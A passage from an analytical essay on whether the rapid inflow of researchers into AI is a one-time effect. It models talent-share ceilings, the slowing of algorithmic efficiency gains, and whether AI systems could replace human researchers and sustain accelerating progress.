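The effect of an influx also depends on its cause. Most newcomers to AI arrived because companies expected large profits and had already decided to spend more on people and machines. A new visa rule or a collapse in hiring elsewhere could bring in just as many people without the added spending. The Soviet mathematicians are a better comparison for that case, at least until budgets grow to match.

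## Whether the inflow is a one-time effect

A field can't keep recruiting at the same rate forever, even if it has jobs and chips for every newcomer. The number of AI researchers is AI's share of technical talent multiplied by the total pool of that talent (L = s × T), so its growth rate is roughly the growth rate of the share plus that of the pool. The pool grows slowly, and the share can't exceed 100%.

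Suppose AI employs 5% of technical talent today and could one day employ 40%. If its share grows by 12% to 21% a year, as it plausibly has, it will reach 40% in 11 to 18 years. After that, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the pool of technical talent, which is about 3% a year judging by American doctorates in relevant subjects.

Nobody knows what share of technically able people work in AI research, or how high that share could go. The limit is surely well below 100%, because hospitals, banks and chip makers also need these people and would raise pay to keep them. AI has the least room left to grow in computer science. By Lu and colleagues' broad count, over 55% of the discipline's papers were about AI in 2025, so that share of papers can't double again.

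### Earlier uses of the argument

The historian Derek de Solla Price applied the same reasoning to science as a whole. According to *An analysis of the abstracts presented at the annual meetings* (2007), he noted that the number of scientists doubled every 10 to 15 years while the world's population took about 50 years to double, and predicted that the number of scientists per person would level off. With doubling times of 12 and 50 years, scientists would go from 1% of the population to 100% in little more than a century.

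The same paper describes a possible case in neuroscience. Attendance at the field's main annual meeting grew exponentially at first, then slowed during the decade in which the US National Institutes of Health doubled its budget, so more money evidently didn't sustain the growth. The paper suggests that talent may have moved to newer fields such as information technology, or that the host cities may have run short of hotel rooms. Attendance at one meeting is a poor measure of a field's workforce, so the case is only suggestive.

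Economists have made the argument about whole economies. Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, argues that American growth has exceeded its long-run rate for more than 50 years because people became better educated, talent went to better uses, and a rising share of the world's workers did research. None of these can continue indefinitely. Jones attributes only about 20% of American growth since 1950 to population growth, and more than 80% to the other factors, in a passage quoted on a Japanese economics blog (himaginary, 2021, *経済成長の過去と未来*).

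*The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) gives figures for estimating how large the slowdown could be. Productivity from new ideas grew by 1.61% a year while research effort grew by 4.2%, so r, the returns to research effort, is about 0.38. If population grew by 1% a year and research effort grew only as fast, productivity would grow by about 0.4% a year at the same r. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that in models of this kind, the steady growth rate of ideas is r times the population growth rate, which human biology limits.

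The gain from a rising share of Americans doing research is a one-time effect, but it has lasted for generations. AI's share of talent has risen much faster, so its gain should end sooner.

### A forecast for the early 2030s

In 2025, Benjamin Todd, who writes about advanced AI, applied the argument to AI. He argues that companies will eventually run out of people to hire if rising difficulty means the research workforce has to double every one to three years. He expects the workforce to grow easily until the end of the decade, but thinks growth will probably slow in the early 2030s unless AI systems can replace researchers by then.

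Todd acknowledges that it is hard to say who belongs in this workforce, and his dates depend on the definition. Suppose the leading laboratories had 10,000 researchers in 2025 and could grow to at most 320,000. Their workforce could then double five times, which would take until 2030 if each doubling took one year and until 2040 if each took three. The early 2030s are therefore near the fast end of his range, although hiring would probably become harder well before the last doubling.

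Laboratories also have more room to grow than the field as a whole, because they can hire people who already work on AI elsewhere. Their staff could keep growing for a while after AI's share of technical talent stopped rising.

Todd expects growth in computing power to slow as well, between about 2028 and 2032, because of limits on money, electricity and chip production. He writes that if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grew by 50% a year instead of tripling, an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5. That seems too long. The product of the two would still grow 2.25-fold each year, and would match 2.5 years of ninefold growth in about seven years. His figure of 14 years would fit if the product grew by only 50% a year.

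He thinks AI systems that transform the economy by around 2030 are roughly as likely as a marked slowdown, though he says his estimate varies between 30% and 80%.

### How quickly progress would slow

If research effort stops growing, the idea production function shows that progress slows gradually instead of stopping. With effort fixed, the growth rate of efficiency (g) depends only on the level already reached, and is proportional to A^(−β). As efficiency grows at rate g, the growth rate itself therefore falls at a rate of βg. This means that 1/g rises by β every year, which gives

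g(t) = g₀ / (1 + βg₀t)

where g₀ is the growth rate when effort stops growing and t is the number of years since then.

If efficiency initially triples every year, g₀ is about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, uses 0.32 for β by default. With these values, the growth rate halves after 1/(βg₀), or about 2.8 years. Efficiency is then growing by a factor of about 1.7 a year, and after ten years by about 28% a year.

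The model also has two main values for crowding (λ), 0.4 for researchers and 0.14 for money. The first comes from Erdil and colleagues' work on chess. Epoch AI gets the second by multiplying the first by 0.35, its assumed percentage rise in research labour for each 1% rise in spending. One table lists the default as 0.0625, apparently by mistake, since the model's other calculations use 0.14. With β at 0.32, r is 1.25 for researchers but only 0.44 for money, so spending has to grow more than twice as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady. The 2.8 years is the same whichever value is used, because λ makes no difference once effort is constant.

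The value of β matters much more. With Erdil and colleagues' chess estimate of 0.48, the growth rate would halve in under two years, and with a β of 1 it would halve in 11 months. If β were zero, progress wouldn't slow, and a larger workforce would raise the growth rate permanently. The ceiling argument therefore depends on research getting harder as AI advances. The chess data support that quite well, but there is less evidence from AI itself.

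A complete freeze is also an extreme case, because it stops the growth of computing power as well as staff. The table compares it with milder cases, assuming that people account for a third of research spending, that people and computers can replace each other moderately well (σ = 1), and that r = 1 and λ = β = 0.32.

| What happens to research inputs | Efficiency gain per year after 5 years | Efficiency gain per year after 10 years | Total gain over 10 years |
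|---|---|---|---|
| Staff keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and computing power 3.3-fold | 3.0× | 3.0× | 59,000× |
| Staff stops growing, computing power still grows 3.3-fold a year | 2.4× | 2.3× | 7,300× |
| Staff grows 3% a year and computing power 50% | 1.7× | 1.5× | 380× |
| Both stop growing | 1.5× | 1.3× | 110× |

Ending the inflow alone slows progress much less than ending the growth in chips. The effect is even smaller if staff had been growing by only 20% a year, the rate for the field as a whole. In that case, efficiency would eventually improve 2.2-fold a year without the inflow and about 2.4-fold with it.

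But these milder results depend on more computing power making up for a shortage of researchers. If it can't, the shortage would hold progress back more each year. Growth in computing power may also falter. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Efficiency may also have a limit. In GATE, progress slows as software approaches a maximum, which the paper sets at 10,000 times the 2025 level in one place and 100,000 times in another. If the maximum is 10,000, then after a 100-fold gain the growth rate would be half what it would be without a limit, however many people joined the field. GATE describes the limit as highly speculative and allows values from 50 times to 100 million times the 2025 level. Even so, the 59,000-fold gain in the first row of the table would exceed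 the lower of the two default values.

### What lasts

When the share of talent going into AI research stops rising, the field's growth slows again, though it keeps the technology it gained. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model of a whole economy. Putting more resources into research raises the level of output and can speed up growth for a while, but population growth still determines the long-run rate.

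The lasting gain depends on r, because a technology's long-run level is proportional to research effort raised to the power of r. Suppose again that AI's share of talent rises from 5% to 40%, and that r is 1. If people were the only input, the technology would end up eight times as good as if the share had stayed at 5%. If people account for a third of effort, an eightfold rise in staff only doubles effort, so the technology ends up twice as good.

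That doubling puts the field about ten months ahead if efficiency is improving 2.2-fold a year, but more than 23 years ahead if efficiency improves by only 3% a year. The inflow's lasting contribution therefore saves more time the slower progress is afterwards.

Some of the faster growth could become permanent if research comes to depend less on people. Besiroglu and colleagues show this in a growth model where AI makes research rely more on capital, such as computers. A growing economy can keep adding capital, and the resulting ideas speed up growth, which pays for more capital.

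In a simple version, suppose r is 0.5, the population grows by 1% a year, and research equipment grows as fast as the economy. Technology then improves by about 0.53% a year in the long run if people account for 90% of research effort, and by 0.67% if they account for half. The increase is permanent but small, and it comes from capital's larger share of research effort, so it would occur whether or not AI had attracted more researchers.

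### How long the share can keep rising

AI's share of new entrants can change much faster than its share of the whole workforce. Suppose careers last 40 years and the talent pool stays the same size, so that 2.5% of the pool retires each year and new graduates take their place. If 40% of these graduates go into AI, up from 10% in the past, AI's share of the pool rises by 0.75 percentage points a year and reaches 40% after 40 years.

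AI's share of the talent pool rises by 0.75 points a year. In the first year, when the share is 10%, that increases the number of AI researchers by 7.5%. By the twentieth year the share is 25%, and the same rise adds only 3%. Turnover spreads the total increase over a whole working life but doesn't make it larger.

The same inflow produces faster percentage growth when a field is small. If AI had 2% of the pool and began to attract 20% of graduates, the number of AI researchers would grow by more than 22% in the first year, close to the field's recent rate. About 18 years later, AI's share would be 10% and growth would have fallen to 4.5%, even with graduates choosing AI as often as before. The field's growth can therefore slow without AI becoming less attractive.

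People who switch to AI in mid-career can expand the field much faster than new graduates can. But the share of talent working in AI can only rise so far, and rapid switching brings it to that limit sooner.

A field that stops growing also needs far fewer new people. Suppose 100,000 people do AI research and 2.5% leave each year. Growing by 20% in a year requires 22,500 entrants, while keeping the number constant requires only 2,500. If growth stopped, recruitment would fall by almost 90%, even if no researcher lost their job. Students who started their training during the boom would be hurt most, as young physicists were around 1970.

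### A larger pool

The inflow could continue for longer before reaching its ceiling if the talent pool grew faster. Agarwal and Gaule's study of olympiad contestants suggests that many able people never get the chance to do research, and Jones lists "finding new Einsteins" first among the forces that could offset a slowdown.

But participation in research can't rise forever either. Suppose technical talent now comes mainly from places with 1.5 billion people, and that schools and universities everywhere eventually train people equally well. A world of eight billion would then have a pool about five times as large, or a little over two doublings.

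That expansion would probably be slow, because it depends on schools as well as employers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the world's supply of effective researchers grows by at most 4% a year. At that rate, the fivefold expansion would take about 43 years. After that, according to the paper, growth would be limited by population growth, which is about 1% a year and falling. GATE's default labour force growth rate is only 0.25% a year, because it is weighted toward rich countries, where populations barely grow.

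A wider pool could therefore support modest growth for decades. It couldn't supply a laboratory that wants 2.5 times as many researchers every year.

### Weaker recruits and departures

A rising share may also add less to research than the head count suggests, because later recruits may be less able or less suited to the work. Ekerdt and Wu found this for American research as a whole. If each doubling of AI's share brought in people 20% less productive than the previous group, three doublings would give the field eight times as many researchers but only about 5.1 times as much research labour.

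AI may have avoided this so far by paying enough to attract very able people from other fields. That would make the recent inflow more valuable than its size suggests, but also harder to repeat, because those fields have a limited number of exceptional people.

The share can fall as well as rise. Governments cut AI funding in the mid-1970s, and companies did so in the late 1980s, after AI systems fell short of their promoters' claims. Many researchers moved to other subjects or stopped calling their work AI. Today's laboratories are exposed to a similar loss of confidence. Cunningham and colleagues note that these laboratories rely largely on outside investment instead of revenue, so their budgets depend on what investors expect.

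If people account for a third of research spending, losing 30% of researchers but keeping the computers would reduce research effort by 11%. With λ at 0.5, progress would slow by only 6%. If investors' money disappeared, computing power would probably shrink too, and a 30% cut in both would slow progress by 16%. Most discoveries would survive in papers and software, although the people who left would take some unwritten know-how with them. A later recovery could bring a second period of fast growth in the share, but much of it would only make up for the earlier loss.

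### AI systems as replacements

The limit on the share of talent that AI research can attract matters less if AI systems can do researchers' work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the research labour available from AI could grow at least 25-fold a year. This assumes that the efficiency of running models of a given ability rises tenfold a year and the computing power available to run them grows 2.5-fold. If AI now contributed 1% as much as human researchers, it would match their contribution in about 17 months at that rate.

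The 25-fold figure refers to how many more copies of a model companies could run. The extra copies would help research only if they can do the work. The paper applies the figure from the point when AI matches human researchers, and whether AI reaches that point depends on what the models can do.

The laboratories report heavy and growing use of AI in research. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a survey Anthropic published with its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, staff said AI made them about four times as productive. Each of the company's engineers merged roughly eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared the research decisions of people and models, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, while models from 2025 did so half the time.

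These measures are weaker than they look. Engineers may merge more code because AI makes it easy to write, even if much of it adds little. People are also poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold. In tests, models generally beat people who had eight to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but the models often failed at complex debugging.

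If laboratories stopped adding staff, AI would have to multiply each researcher's productivity by about 2.5 every year to keep efficiency tripling annually. A fourfold gain between February 2025, when the benefit was still doubtful, and April 2026 equals about 3.3-fold a year, which would be enough. METR's range equals about 1.3-fold to 1.7-fold a year, which wouldn't replace the laboratories' hiring but would more than replace growth of 15% to 25% a year in the field as a whole.

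But these gains so far cover little more than a year. Most research tools give a one-time boost, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the photocopier as an example. The first successful plain-paper model, from 1959, saved researchers trips to the library and presumably helped the engineers who designed the next one, but the effect soon faded. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and then stops improving, it adds two doublings of research labour, the same as a rise in AI research's share of talent from 10% to 40%. The tools have to keep improving to replace a continuing inflow of talent.

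Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, writes that the size of the gain depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the work overall. If AI does three-quarters of a researcher's work instantly and the remaining quarter takes as long as before, the researcher becomes four times as productive, and a faster model can't improve on that. Raising AI's share to 90% allows a tenfold gain, and 99% allows a 100-fold gain. Like talent share, AI's share of tasks can't exceed 100%, but each further point of AI's share adds more productivity than the last, whereas each further point of talent share adds the same number of people.

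AI labour also competes for scarce chips. The share of OpenAI's research computing used for internal coding has risen 100-fold, but it can't keep rising at that rate for long because it can't exceed 100%. Once it levels off, AI labour can grow only as fast as OpenAI's supply of chips and the efficiency of its models, unless the models also become more capable.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's contribution could keep progress accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, where an efficiency gain of roughly 15% adds about one point. With r at 1, progress sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive, because that is enough to produce the next point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released in February 2025. If productivity rose fourfold over those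 16 points, the gain was about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold.

The comparison depends heavily on r. If r were 2, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the 9% gain implied by the fourfold figure would just exceed it. If r were 0.6, the threshold would be about 26%. But the 9% assumes that every research input became four times as productive. If people account for a third of research spending and computers are no more productive than before, the gain falls to about 3% per point. METR's figures would give even less. The evidence therefore counts against a self-sustaining acceleration so far, although Cunningham and colleagues think that AI's contribution per point is rising.

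They also describe ways an acceleration could begin and then stop. AI may improve only some parts of the training process, so that the parts it can't improve account for more and more of the cost. Other parts have little room for improvement: if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Each improvement would produce a spurt of growth and then level off, much like a rise in the talent share.

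Forecasters disagree about how likely a lasting acceleration is. In an August 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would become three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. The two forecasts concern different events, and Clark's company has a commercial interest in the outcome.

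CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds no consensus among experts on whether AI progress will accelerate or level off, and warns that new data may not settle the matter because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works. Someone who thinks a few hard tasks limit the pace of research can accept that coding has become much faster and still expect progress to level off. More informative evidence would come from a laboratory that stopped hiring researchers while its computing power kept growing at the usual rate. If its algorithms continued to improve as fast as before for several years, AI systems would probably be doing the work of the researchers it hadn't hired.
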